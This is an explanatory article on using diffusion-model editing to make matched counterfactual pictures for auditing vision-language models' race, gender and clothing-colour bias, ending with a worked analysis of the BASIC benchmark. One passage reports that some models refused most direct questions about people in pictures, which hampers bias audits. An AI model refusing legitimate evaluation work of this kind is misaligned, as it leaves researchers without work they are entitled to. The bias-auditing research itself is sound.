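# Counterfactual images made by diffusion editing for measuring race, gender and clothing-colour bias

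## Why auditors compare edited versions of one picture

A counterfactual image set is a group of pictures made from one starting picture so that they differ in a few chosen attributes of the person shown and, ideally, in nothing else. Researchers use these sets to test vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and return either text or a score for how well the two match. For example, an image editor can turn a picture of a chess player into versions showing a man and a woman from each of six racial groups, then dress all twelve people in white, blue and red, making 36 pictures of one scene. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, built sets of this kind for their benchmark BASIC, gave each picture to a model with the same request, "Describe this person objectively", and compared the descriptions. If the model describes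 the men as skilful and the women as graceful, the chessboard is unlikely to be the reason, because it appears in every picture.

The starting picture is the seed image, and each edited version of it is a variant. A bias audit tests whether a model's outputs differ systematically between social groups under matched conditions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, define social bias in almost the same words. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) adds unfairness to its definition, describing bias as a disproportionate weight for or against a group, "usually in a way considered to be unfair". An audit can measure the difference, but whether it is unfair is a judgement that depends on what people use the model for. Race and gender here mean what a viewer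 would read from the picture, which may not match how anyone identifies.

### What photographs of different people leave uncontrolled

An auditor can test a model for gender bias without editing any pictures, by asking it the same question about photographs of women and of men and comparing the answers. But the two sets of photographs differ in more than gender. A feature that varies with the attribute under test and can itself change the model's output is called a confounder. If the women in the photographs stand in kitchens more often than the men do, a model that reacts only to kitchens will seem to react to gender.

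Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict the gender label of pictures from COCO and OpenImages, two large photo collections, after removing most of each picture. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random picture with one label above a random picture with the other, so guessing scores 50%. With the person hidden behind a solid rectangle and only the surroundings visible, the classifier scored 70.8% on COCO and 63.0% on OpenImages. With only the average red, green and blue values of each picture, it still scored 58.0% and 59.1%, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women, mostly light-skinned, were photographed close up. Pose also helped predict gender, since the men appeared smaller and in motion and the women larger and standing still.

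More careful collection does not remove this problem, and sometimes it is not meant to. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, collected with consent and with self-reported attributes. Participants could send in pictures they had already taken, because the researchers wanted variety in location, clothing and conditions. That variety suits a test of how a face detector will perform in the world. But it also means two people will rarely appear in the same room and outfit, and an analyst can adjust only for recorded differences.

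Confounding can change the result of an audit. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, re-examined a well-known benchmark of parliamentarians' portraits, on which commercial systems had misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women far more often than anyone else's. Hair length was correlated with skin colour in those portraits, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. The researchers generated artificial faces in groups of eight, one for each combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders, and had people rate what they saw. On these faces, two classifiers that had misjudged dark-skinned women most often in the portraits made more errors on women with short hair, while skin tone made no consistent difference.

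This does not show that the commercial systems are unbiased, because nobody tested them on the matched faces. The matching was also imperfect, since the generator tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women, and the earrings may have helped the classifiers on the group in question. Still, the experiment shows why a gap measured on photographs of different people is hard to attribute to race or gender.

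### How far the surroundings move a bias score

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) give the fullest evidence for today's kind of model in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. They took four photo benchmarks commonly used for gender audits and first tested how well a classifier could predict the person's gender from one aspect of the picture alone. They shrank each picture to an eight-by-eight grid of pixels to test colour, and used a similar coarse grid for lighting. They kept only a list of the objects a detector found to test objects, and blacked out the person to test background. They balanced the genders, so random guessing would be right half the time.

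| Benchmark | Pictures | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 4,724 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 28,785 | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 5,960 | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 10,862 | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Objects are the strongest predictor of gender, partly because the detector's list can include clothing, such as a skirt. Lighting predicts almost nothing about gender except in the PHASE dataset.

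A correlation of this sort does harm only if the model under audit responds to the correlated feature. The reasoning of Hirota and colleagues fits in one line. Write *g* for gender, *b* for the surroundings and *o* for the model's output:

$$p(o \mid g) = \int p(o \mid g, b)\, p(b \mid g)\, db$$

A model that ignores gender can still give an answer more often for women than for men, because each group's rate depends on how often its members appear in different surroundings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "yes" to a question about sales talent for 60% of indoor pictures and 40% of outdoor ones, regardless of who is in them. If 70% of the women but only 30% of the men are indoors, the model answers "yes" for 54% of the women and 46% of the men. An audit comparing these rates would report an eight-point gender gap.

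To see how much of this happens in practice, *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) changed one feature at a time and repeated the audit. The edits shifted the hue of the whole picture, changed its brightness, blacked out 10, 20 or 30% of the detected objects, or blurred everything except the person, each at three strengths. In a check reported in the appendix, human viewers named the same gender as the original label for at least 99.5% of the altered pictures.

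The researchers audited six generative models, which answer in text, and five variants of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. They asked the generative models 81 yes-no-unsure questions about personality, skills and occupations, and calculated the bias score as the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. They used the CLIP variants to rank the pictures against neutral captions such as "A photo of a doctor", then measured how far the top 1,000 departed from an even split between men and women.

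Mild edits changed the scores substantially. At the weakest setting, a light background blur caused the largest shifts, 175% of the original score among the generative models and 43% among the CLIP variants. Across all three strengths, the largest shifts were 203% and 51%, respectively. Masking a tenth of the objects shifted the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a generative model, by 20% on average. Changing hue had a moderate effect, shifting generative models' scores by up to about 26%, though usually by much less, and CLIP variants' scores by less than 8%. Changing brightness had little effect, with shifts below 10% for the generative models and below 3% for the CLIP variants, except on PHASE, where they reached 13%. PHASE is also the only benchmark in which lighting predicts gender, so the formula would suggest a larger shift there.

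Percentage changes look large when the starting score is small. The 175% increase is for mPLUG-Owl3, whose gap on COCO-gender grew from 0.92 to 2.53 percentage points when the background was blurred. Because the gap grew, the background had, if anything, been hiding a difference between men and women in this case. A model may also react to the blur itself, which is unusual in a photograph, rather than to the loss of a kitchen or sports field. Features that predicted gender better tended to move the score more when disturbed, but only loosely, with a correlation of 0.31 for generative models and 0.54 for CLIP variants.

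The claim that such benchmarks often measure reactions to context "rather than gender bias" goes somewhat further than the data support. The data do show that the shifts are as large as the gaps auditors report, which is already a serious problem. Masking objects also changed the rankings on FACET, where Qwen2-VL went from the least biased generative model to the second most biased, although its original lead over the next two models was less than a tenth of a point. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing every bias score together with its sensitivity to such disturbances.

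The experiment excluded generative image editors for two reasons. Text-to-image models carry gender, racial and cultural stereotypes, which could leak into the altered pictures. They also lack precise control, so a request to change one thing may change several without anyone noticing. Both objections apply fully to counterfactual image sets. But hue shifts and blurs can only disturb the surroundings. They cannot turn the man at the chessboard into a woman, and they can show that a score is fragile but not what it would be if the surroundings matched. A slight tint over a whole photograph also doesn't show what happens when a shirt goes from white to red.

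An alternative to editing the pictures is to change the question. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, attach a face photograph as if it showed the user and ask for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. One reason for this approach was that models often decline direct questions about people in pictures. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 49–97% of prompts from four earlier benchmarks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81–100%. Asking for a plain description avoids the refusals, but the model may also describe the surroundings, such as a kitchen. The story task avoids both problems. However, it measures how a model treats its user, so an auditor who wants to know how a model describes the person in the picture still needs matched pictures.

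### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The editors that produced BASIC and many similar sets are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a large number of captioned pictures in fixed steps until nothing of the originals remains. A neural network then learns to reverse the process, removing a little noise at a time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as a series of small denoising problems that together teach the network to turn noise back into data. To generate a new picture, the program applies the network repeatedly, starting from pure noise. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), this method now underlies state-of-the-art generators of images, audio and video.

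In Stable Diffusion XL, the generator that Choi and colleagues used, a separate network first compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image. The model denoises this grid rather than the pixels, and a decoder expands the result to full size. The denoising network also takes in the text prompt, encoded as numbers, at every step, so the picture gradually becomes closer to what the words describe. An editor can also start from a seed image with some noise added instead of from pure noise. Part of the old scene then survives, and the new prompt shapes the rest.

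Editing produces a picture that nobody took, which limits what "counterfactual" can mean. The word usually refers to another course of events, such as how a woman's life would have gone had she been born a man. An image set doesn't show this. The chess player in BASIC never existed, because the seed image was also generated. Balakrishnan and colleagues make the same point about their artificial faces, which have no gender or ethnicity of their own, only an appearance that onlookers classify much as they classify a statue. Yet even they later slip into describing a face as a real person, when they ask whether an algorithm would still have erred if "the same person" had had another skin colour.

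In a bias audit, a counterfactual is a matched picture that goes to the same model with the same request. It does not show what a person's life would have been like had she grown up as a member of another group, even when the edit starts from a photograph of a real lawyer, as Chen and colleagues' edits do. Her schooling, job and clothes might all have been different, and the edit deliberately keeps the job and clothes the same. Researchers also disagree about what an edit of "race" alters.

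## What the strength and guidance settings do

Two settings largely determine how an image editor turns the chess player from a man into a woman while keeping the chessboard. The editing strength, from 0 to 1, sets how much noise the program adds to the seed image, and so how much of it the model redraws. The guidance scale, which Stable Diffusion users often set between 5 and 12, sets how strongly the prompt shapes the new picture. If either is too low, the player may still look like a man. If the strength is too high, the chess pieces move, and if the guidance scale is too high, the colours turn garish. These unintended changes may affect a vision-language model's output, so badly chosen settings can lead to a false finding of bias.

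### Adding noise to a picture and removing it again

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of editing so that people who cannot draw could turn a few painted strokes of colour into a realistic picture of a bedroom or church. The method adds noise to the strokes until the hard edges and flat patches disappear, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Paid judges found its bedrooms more realistic than those of four rival methods in 80–98% of comparisons.

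In Stable Diffusion, the program does this to the latent version of the seed image:

1. It multiplies the strength by the planned number of steps. At a strength of 0.7 and 50 steps, it skips the first 15 steps and runs the last 35.
2. It draws random noise and mixes it with the latent image, in the proportion that belongs to the first step it will run.
3. It removes the noise over those 35 steps, using the new prompt.

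McCormick (2022) notes that the code runs one more step than this multiplication gives, for example 41 instead of 40.

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by editing the same painted strokes with different amounts of noise. They measured realism by comparing the results statistically with real photographs, and faithfulness by the squared distance from the strokes. More noise made the pictures more realistic but less faithful. Starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable strokes. A completely white canvas needed much more noise because no realistic picture is close to it.

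They also proved a limit on how far an edit can move from its starting picture. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\lVert x_{\text{start}} - x_{\text{edited}} \rVert^2 \le \sigma^2\left(C\sigma^2 + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\right)$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the added noise, *d* is the number of values in the picture and *C* is a ceiling on the squared size of the network's output. The limit rises with the noise, as one would expect. But it covers only the total change. The same total could come from a new face over an untouched chessboard, which an auditor wants, or from small shifts everywhere, which an auditor does not want.

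The range of 0.3 to 0.6 does not apply to bias audits. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the user had already painted the desired change, and the noise only had to remove what looked unreal about it. In a counterfactual image set, the change comes from the prompt, while the seed image still shows the old gender or shirt. The noise has to hide enough of the old attribute for the model to draw a new one, which can require more noise.

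### How much of the seed image survives

The mixing in step 2 follows a short formula. Write *x*₀ for the latent version of the seed image, *n* for random noise with a variance of 1, and *a*ₜ for the share of the seed image's variance left at step *t*. The noisy latent image is then

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

The designers of a diffusion model decide in advance how much noise each training step adds. This list of amounts is the noise schedule. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, give the one for Stable Diffusion, which has 1,000 steps:

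$$\beta_t = \left(\sqrt{0.00085}\,(1-i) + \sqrt{0.012}\,i\right)^2, \qquad i = \frac{t-1}{999}$$

Step *t* adds noise with variance *β*ₜ, which rises from 0.00085 at the first step to 0.012 at the last. Multiplying together all the values of 1 − *β* up to step *t* gives *a*ₜ. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), which describes a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, confirms that the XL model uses this kind of flawed schedule too. A strength of 0.7 corresponds to step 700, and the formulas give these values:

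| Strength | Steps run, of 50 | Weight on the seed image | Weight on the noise | Seed image's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 4% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.5% |

The last column is based on an assumed variance of about 1 for the latent image. Programs start from slightly different steps among the 1,000, which can shift the weights by up to about 0.03.

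Strength is therefore a poor guide to the percentage of the picture that changes. At 0.5, noise makes up nearly three quarters of what the network receives. Raising the strength from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the weight on the seed image by a third. The effect of a given strength also varies between models. Lin and colleagues also list an older schedule, in which *β* rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Under that schedule, a strength of 0.5 leaves a weight of 0.28 on the seed image, about as much as 0.7 leaves in Stable Diffusion. An auditor who copies a strength from a paper that used another generator may get a very different edit.

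The last row of the table shows that a weight of 0.068 remains on the original picture even at the final training step, which Lin and colleagues consider a design flaw. This weight mainly preserves the picture's broadest features, such as the average of each colour channel, and the network learns during training to keep that average. When it later generates a picture from pure noise, whose average is always near zero, it keeps that average too, so the result has medium brightness even if the prompt is "Solid black color". Lin and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a corrected schedule, and it produced very dark and very bright pictures on request.

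The flaw affects editing differently. The average that remains in the noisy latent image comes from the seed image, and the network has learned to keep it, so variants should tend to share the seed image's overall brightness and tint, even at high strength. This follows from the formula, but Lin and colleagues did not test it. The effect helps an auditor who changes only the face, but makes it harder to turn a large white garment dark blue.

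The rest of the scene is much more likely to change at these settings. According to the *Diffusers documentation* for the open-source Hugging Face library that Choi and colleagues used, strengths near 1.0 produce pictures whose content is no longer consistent with the input. The library's default strength for Stable Diffusion is 0.8, which is better suited to creating new pictures than to producing the matched pictures an audit needs.

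### Why a shirt needs more noise than a face

Noise hides small features first. The program draws a separate random value for every cell of the latent image, so the noise partly cancels out over a large area, while a feature that covers the whole area does not. Averaging over 100 cells makes the noise ten times smaller. The clarity of a feature that covers *N* cells is therefore roughly

$$\sqrt{N} \times \frac{\sqrt{a_t}}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

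if the feature stands out from its surroundings by one standard deviation of the latent image. Well above 1, the feature is still readable. Well below 1, the noise drowns it. Stable Diffusion XL turns a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which gives these values for features of different sizes:

| Feature | Cells | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.7 | Strength 0.8 | Strength 1.0 |
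|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eye | 2 × 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A hand | 10 × 10 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| A shirt | 40 × 40 | 25 | 12 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| The whole picture | 128 × 128 | 79 | 39 | 25 | 8.8 |

The sizes are only examples, and a trained network can do better than the table suggests by using what it has learned about bodies, such as guessing where a hand is from a visible arm. Still, the table explains the main pattern. At a strength of 0.7, the shape of an eye has gone and the model has to draw a new one, so it can easily follow a prompt for a different face. The white of the shirt is still obvious in the latent image, so a prompt for a red shirt conflicts with it.

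More strength makes the shirt's original white less obvious and gives the prompt more steps in which to take effect. But going from 0.7 to 0.8 also reduces the clarity of every feature by a third. The hand, with a clarity of 2.0, is then much harder to make out than the shirt, at 7.9. The pose is therefore at risk before the white has gone, and no strength can hide the shirt's colour while keeping the position of the fingers. Choi and colleagues used a strength of 0.7 for race and gender and raised it to 0.8 for clothing colour, as expected from this reasoning.

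Editing the clothing colour at a strength of 0.8 also changes the person. Most of the details that distinguish one face from another are as small as an eye, and few survive at this strength. If the prompt still names an Indian woman, the model will probably draw one, but she may look older, thinner or more cheerful than she did in the original white clothes. If a vision-language model then describes the woman in blue as warmer than the woman in white, the cause may be her smile rather than the colour of her clothes.

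The random seed matters for the same reason. It determines the noise that the program mixes in, which at high strength makes up most of what the network receives. When the auditor uses one seed for all variants of a picture, the network begins each edit from the same noisy latent image, and only the prompts differ. With a new seed for each variant, the men and women also differ by chance in whatever the noise has hidden. A shared seed does not prevent all unintended differences, because a small difference in the prompt can grow over 35 steps. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, warn that even "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" may produce very different cats.

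### How the guidance scale exaggerates the prompt

At each step the network predicts the noise in the current latent image, and the program removes part of it. Guidance alters this prediction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict noise both with and without a description, by leaving out the description at random during training. When generating a picture, they run the network both ways at every step and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. In the form that Lin and colleagues give,

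$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

Here *ε*pos is the prediction with the prompt, *ε*neg is the prediction with empty text or a negative prompt, and *w* is the guidance scale. When *w* is 1, *ε*neg cancels out and the prompt has its ordinary effect.

Each prediction in Stable Diffusion XL contains 65,536 numbers. Suppose one of them is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. The formula gives 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1 at a scale of 9, and 1.3 at a scale of 11. The scale has no effect where the two predictions agree, so guidance acts mostly on the parts of the picture that the prompt describes. But the predictions rarely agree exactly. If a value in a patch of wall is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.21 with it, a scale of 11 gives 0.31. A prompt for a woman can therefore also change the wall behind her, especially at higher scales.

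Not all papers define the guidance scale the same way. Ho and Salimans write the formula so that 0, rather than 1, gives the prompt its ordinary effect. In their notation, the default of 7.5 that Hugging Face lists for Stable Diffusion would be 6.5.

Guidance is meant to make pictures match their descriptions better, but it also makes them less varied. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, describes the same trade-off. Ho and Salimans illustrate it with an artificial example of three overlapping classes, each a round cloud of points. As guidance increases, each class moves away from the other two and shrinks into a smaller area, where a classifier would be most confident of the label. In their pictures of malamutes, a breed of sled dog, more guidance also makes the dogs look more alike.

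If the same happens with people, a high guidance scale will produce women and Black men who are easy to recognise as such, and fewer people whose appearance is less typical of their group. Ho and Salimans did not test this, but it follows from what guidance does. Recognisable pictures help an audit because viewers will agree about which group each one shows. But the typical woman in the generator's training pictures may also have long hair and make-up, and guidance exaggerates these along with everything else associated with the word "woman", so the audit then compares stereotyped versions of the groups.

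High scales also spoil the colours by enlarging the predicted values. In the example, a prediction of 0.3 becomes 1.3, and if many of the 65,536 values grow like this, the latent image moves outside the range that the decoder normally receives. Lin and colleagues found that large scales overexpose pictures, especially after they had corrected the noise schedule. Hugging Face's *Perturbed-Attention Guidance*, the manual page for a related method, mentions smoother textures and slightly saturated colours when the scale of either that method or ordinary guidance is too large.

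Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by shrinking the guided prediction until its values have the same spread as the prediction with the prompt alone. This alone made pictures look plain, so they mix 70% of the shrunken prediction with 30% of the original, at a guidance scale of 7.5.

An audit of clothing colour has particular reason to avoid oversaturation. If an auditor makes the blue and red pictures at a higher guidance scale than the white ones, because the shirt would otherwise stay white, the coloured pictures may also have smoother skin and stronger contrast throughout. A comparison of blue with white will then include these differences, but a comparison of blue with red will mostly avoid them because both were made at the same scale.

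### What a negative prompt can and cannot do

The formula also shows how negative prompts work. If a user writes "low resolution" as a negative prompt, those words replace the empty text in *ε*neg. The program then moves the picture away from what the network would draw for "low resolution" and towards what it would draw for the main prompt. This makes the unwanted feature less likely but cannot rule it out.

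A negative prompt works best when it names something visible. "White clothes" is a reasonable negative prompt for a picture of a man in blue, because the network has learned from many captions what white clothes look like. The guidance calculation then exaggerates the difference between white and blue clothes.

Choi and colleagues used the phrases "different pose" and "different background" to keep their scenes constant, but the program encodes these phrases without the seed image. The encoding of "different pose" is the same whether the chess player is sitting or standing, so it can't mean "different from the seed image", as a person would read it. The network does receive the noisy latent image, which retains some of the pose, but it has no clean copy to compare with and wasn't trained to make the comparison. It can only predict noise for a picture whose caption contains "different pose",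 whatever such pictures tend to look like. If the pose stays the same after an edit, it is because of what the noise left of the seed image.

Choi and colleagues' phrase "any color except blue", in the negative prompt for blue clothes, has a similar weakness. It works only if the text encoder represents the word "except" correctly. If the encoding mainly reflects "color" and "blue", the program steers the image away from blue, the colour the main prompt requests. An auditor can easily check such phrases by making the same edits with and without them, using the same random seeds, and comparing how much the pose or colour changes.

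### Separate scales for the picture and the text

The network can compare its output with the seed image only if it receives that image. Brooks and colleagues built an editor by training a version of Stable Diffusion to take in a clean copy of the seed image at every step, together with an instruction such as "have her ride a dragon". They trained it on 454,445 examples they had made, each with a picture, a written instruction and an edited picture. GPT-3, a language model, wrote the instructions, and Stable Diffusion drew the pictures.

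With two inputs, the program can exaggerate the effect of each one separately. Write *I* for the seed image, *T* for the instruction and ∅ for an input left empty:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[\epsilon(I,\varnothing) - \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[\epsilon(I,T) - \epsilon(I,\varnothing)]$$

The first bracket is the difference the seed image makes, and the second is the difference the instruction makes once the seed image is present. Raising the image scale *s*I keeps the result closer to the seed image, and raising the text scale *s*T strengthens the edit. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with an image scale of 1 to 1.5 and a text scale of 5 to 10.

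They compared their editor with SDEdit, run on Stable Diffusion at strengths from 0.3 to 0.9, with a text scale of 7.5 for both. They used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were before and after the edit, and how well the change in the picture matched the change in the caption. When edits matched the caption equally well, their editor kept the picture clearly more similar to the original. They also report that SDEdit "struggles to preserve identity" and to change one object without the others, especially in large edits.

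The comparison somewhat favours the new editor, because Brooks and colleagues used the second measure to select its training pictures. CLIP similarity is also too coarse to show whether a hand has moved. But the complaint about identity is consistent with the calculation above, in which the details of a face are lost by a strength of 0.7.

An editor with access to the seed image can still make large changes that nobody requested, as some of Brooks and colleagues' results show. Instructions to make people look like flight attendants or doctors produced pictures that followed the usual associations between profession and gender. In an audit that edits occupation, such an editor could change gender too.

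For the pictures in their paper, they adjusted the two scales for each example until the balance looked right. That is sensible for making a good picture, but in an audit it would let the settings differ between the men and the women.

### How the guidance scale changes who appears

The guidance scale can change the people in the pictures even when the prompt stays the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and the newer FLUX.2. The prompts described a photo of the face of a person in one of 33 occupations, without mentioning gender. For each occupation, they made 300 pictures at each of five guidance scales, in three batches with different random seeds. They used CLIP to label each person's gender and left out pictures where its confidence was below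 70%.

For each occupation, they then subtracted the lowest share of women at any scale from the highest. The average difference was 15.9 percentage points on FLUX.2, with scales from 1 to 5, and 9.9 points on Stable Diffusion 3, with scales from 1.5 to 7.5 and four different wordings of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, the mix of four racial groups also differed by an average of 20.2 points between the two scales that were furthest apart.

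The shift was usually towards men. Kim and colleagues compared results at the lowest and highest scales with official US employment figures for 25 occupations, using the four wordings for each. In FLUX.2, a higher scale raised the share of men in 96.2% of the cases where men hold most of the real jobs, but raised the share of women in only 39.6% of the cases where women do.

They attribute the imbalance to the prediction for empty text, which the guidance formula subtracts. In both newer models, this prediction seems to lean towards women, so moving away from it means moving towards men. When they tested this by shifting the encoding of the empty text towards "male", the imbalance shrank in both models, which supports the explanation. Negative prompts take the place of the empty text, so they can also skew the picture. If the network's prediction for "bad anatomy" leans towards one group,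 the program will push the picture towards another, even though the phrase has nothing to do with gender.

Part of the measured shift could come from the labelling. People may be harder to classify in pictures made with little guidance, so the 70% rule may remove more pictures at low guidance scales than at high ones. If the removed pictures had a higher share of women or men than the rest, the gender mix would seem to change. This seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 15.9 points, but Kim and colleagues' summary figures do not separate the effect of labelling from that of guidance.

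These results come from pictures made from text alone, so applying them to edited pictures is an inference. Editing starts from a seed image, and the prompt normally names the gender and race the auditor wants, which constrains the output much more. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in which Kim and colleagues used two existing methods to assign a gender to each picture. The share of women still moved by 10.2 points across the scales with one method and by 8.6 with the other. The first method failed more often at high scales, where the occupation in the prompt overrode the assigned gender, and the second failed more often at low scales. Neither method started from a seed image or simply added "woman" to the prompt.

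The attributes the prompt leaves open are probably a greater concern for an audit. "Latino man, a nurse" specifies gender but not age, build, hair or expression. If guidance can shift the gender mix when the prompt doesn't specify gender, it can presumably shift these other attributes too, and by different amounts for different groups.

In a small test with coloured digits in place of people, about two thirds of the shift happened between the two lowest scales. If image editors behave the same way, changing the scale from 9 to 11 should matter less than changing it from 1 to 3. Kim and colleagues did not test Stable Diffusion XL, though, so the effect is still worth measuring there.

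### Choosing the two settings

Meng and colleagues suggest finding the right amount of noise by binary search. The user starts with a value between 0.3 and 0.6, then raises it if the result should be more realistic or lowers it if the result should be more faithful to the input. For a large collection, they suggest searching on one randomly chosen picture and using the same value for the rest, which worked well in their experiments.

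Testing the settings on one picture isn't enough for an audit, because some edits may need much more noise than others. Turning an Asian man in a white shirt into an Asian woman in a white shirt may take little noise, while turning him into a Black woman in a blue shirt may take much more. A strength that suits the first edit could leave the second unfinished. The auditor also has to choose the strength and guidance scale together, since each can partly substitute for the other. If the shirt stays white at a strength of 0.7, the auditor can raise the strength, which may change the pose, or raise the guidance scale, which may distort the colours.

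A manageable test would use ten seed images with different scenes, four strengths from 0.5 to 0.8, and guidance scales of 5, 7.5 and 10. Running each of twelve race and gender combinations with two random seeds would produce 2,880 pictures, about a sixth of the number in BASIC. Clothing colour needs a separate test, probably with higher strengths.

For each pair of settings, the auditor measures how often viewers see the intended attribute, separately for each group, and how much everything else has changed, such as the position of the hands and the objects in the background. A reasonable rule is to set a minimum success rate that every group must reach and, among the pairs that meet it, choose the one that changes the rest of the picture least.

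Suppose, with invented numbers, that viewers recognise the intended person in 97% of the images meant to show men and 82% of those meant to show women at a strength of 0.6, and in 98% and 96% at 0.7. At 0.6, an auditor who discards the failures will lose six times as many women as men, even though the average success rate of about 90% may look good enough. The women who remain may also be the most stereotypical ones. At 0.7 the losses are small and nearly equal, so it is the better setting even though it changes the background more.

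Every variant in the comparison should go through the editor with the same strength, guidance scale, number of steps and random seed, even the variant that keeps the seed image's original attribute. If that variant skips the editor, it will be the only one without the editor's smoother textures and small shifts, and that alone will make its group differ from the others.

The auditor should also fix the settings before showing any picture to the vision-language model under test. Otherwise the auditor may favour, even unintentionally, the settings that give the more striking result. Repeating part of the audit afterwards at a neighbouring strength and guidance scale shows how much the result depends on these settings. If a gender gap of four points at a strength of 0.7 falls to one point at 0.6, and the intended gender is equally clear at both, much of the gap probably comes from other changes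 that the extra noise made to the pictures.

Sometimes no combination of strength and guidance works, because the clothes change colour only at strengths that also move the hands. Strength applies to the whole picture, so the auditor then needs a way to edit the clothes without changing the hands, such as a mask that limits redrawing to the clothes.

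## A worked case: one scene in 36 versions

BASIC uses no masks. Choi and colleagues redrew the whole picture to change a person's race and gender, then redrew the result to change the clothes. The blue and red pictures therefore went through the editor once more than the white ones, so comparing blue with white measures the effect of the extra pass as well as that of the colour. An auditor can correct this with fairly little work, but the benchmark also has problems with the wording of its colour prompts and with what its filters let through.

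### From 181 occupations to 36 pictures of a scene

Choi and colleagues started from 181 occupations. For each one they asked a language model for short descriptions of a person at work. The actions had to be gender-neutral, "simple-to-sketch" and distinctive enough for a viewer to guess the job from the action alone. With five actions per occupation, this gave 905 scenes. Stable Diffusion XL then produced 36 pictures of each scene in three stages:

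1. It drew the seed image from text alone, in 50 steps at a guidance scale of 9. The prompt began with "Asian man" and the action, and went on "wearing pure white clothes, gray background, professional photography, high detail, high quality".
2. It edited the seed image 11 times at a strength of 0.7, each time with a different race or gender in the prompt. Together with the seed image, this gave a man and a woman from each of six groups (Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and White), all in white.
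3. It edited each of these 12 pictures twice more, once for blue clothes and once for red, at a strength of 0.8 and a guidance scale of 11.

The paper's appendix doesn't list a guidance scale for the second stage, though 9 seems likely. It also doesn't list a random seed, so a reader can't tell whether all the edits of a scene started from the same noise.

Some of the prompts contradict themselves. The appendix's example for a doctor specifies both "in a hospital corridor" and a grey background, a conflict the generator may resolve differently for different variants. The occupation list includes "Delivery Man", so half the prompts for this job presumably describe a woman as a delivery man, while those for "Maid" have the same problem with men. The doctor prompt also includes the words "confident and professional". Every variant shares those words, so they favour no group, but they may make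 a vision-language model less likely to describe one doctor as more confident than another.

Every person in BASIC starts from a seed image of an Asian man. At a strength of 0.7, large shapes survive the noise much better than faces do, so the women probably keep the build and stance of the man in the seed image. This helps keep the scene constant, but a woman in BASIC may also stand and dress more like a man than a woman generated from scratch would. The men, too, would look different if the seed images had shown women. Rebuilding fifty scenes from a picture of a Black woman, for example, would show whether an audit's results depend on the starting person.

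### What the filters remove

The 905 scenes gave 32,580 pictures, one for each of the 36 variants of each scene. Choi and colleagues then used CLIP to filter out pictures whose similarity to their prompt was below 0.2 and pictures with unsafe content such as nudity. If a single picture failed, they dropped the whole occupation. This left 102 occupations, 510 scenes and 18,360 pictures.

The rule has a clear advantage, since every remaining occupation has all of its variants and no group loses more pictures than another. But each occupation has 180 pictures, so it has 180 chances to fail. If failures were independent of one another, a failure rate of only about 0.3% would be enough to remove 79 of the 181 occupations:

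$$(1 - 0.0032)^{180} \approx 0.56 \approx \frac{102}{181}$$

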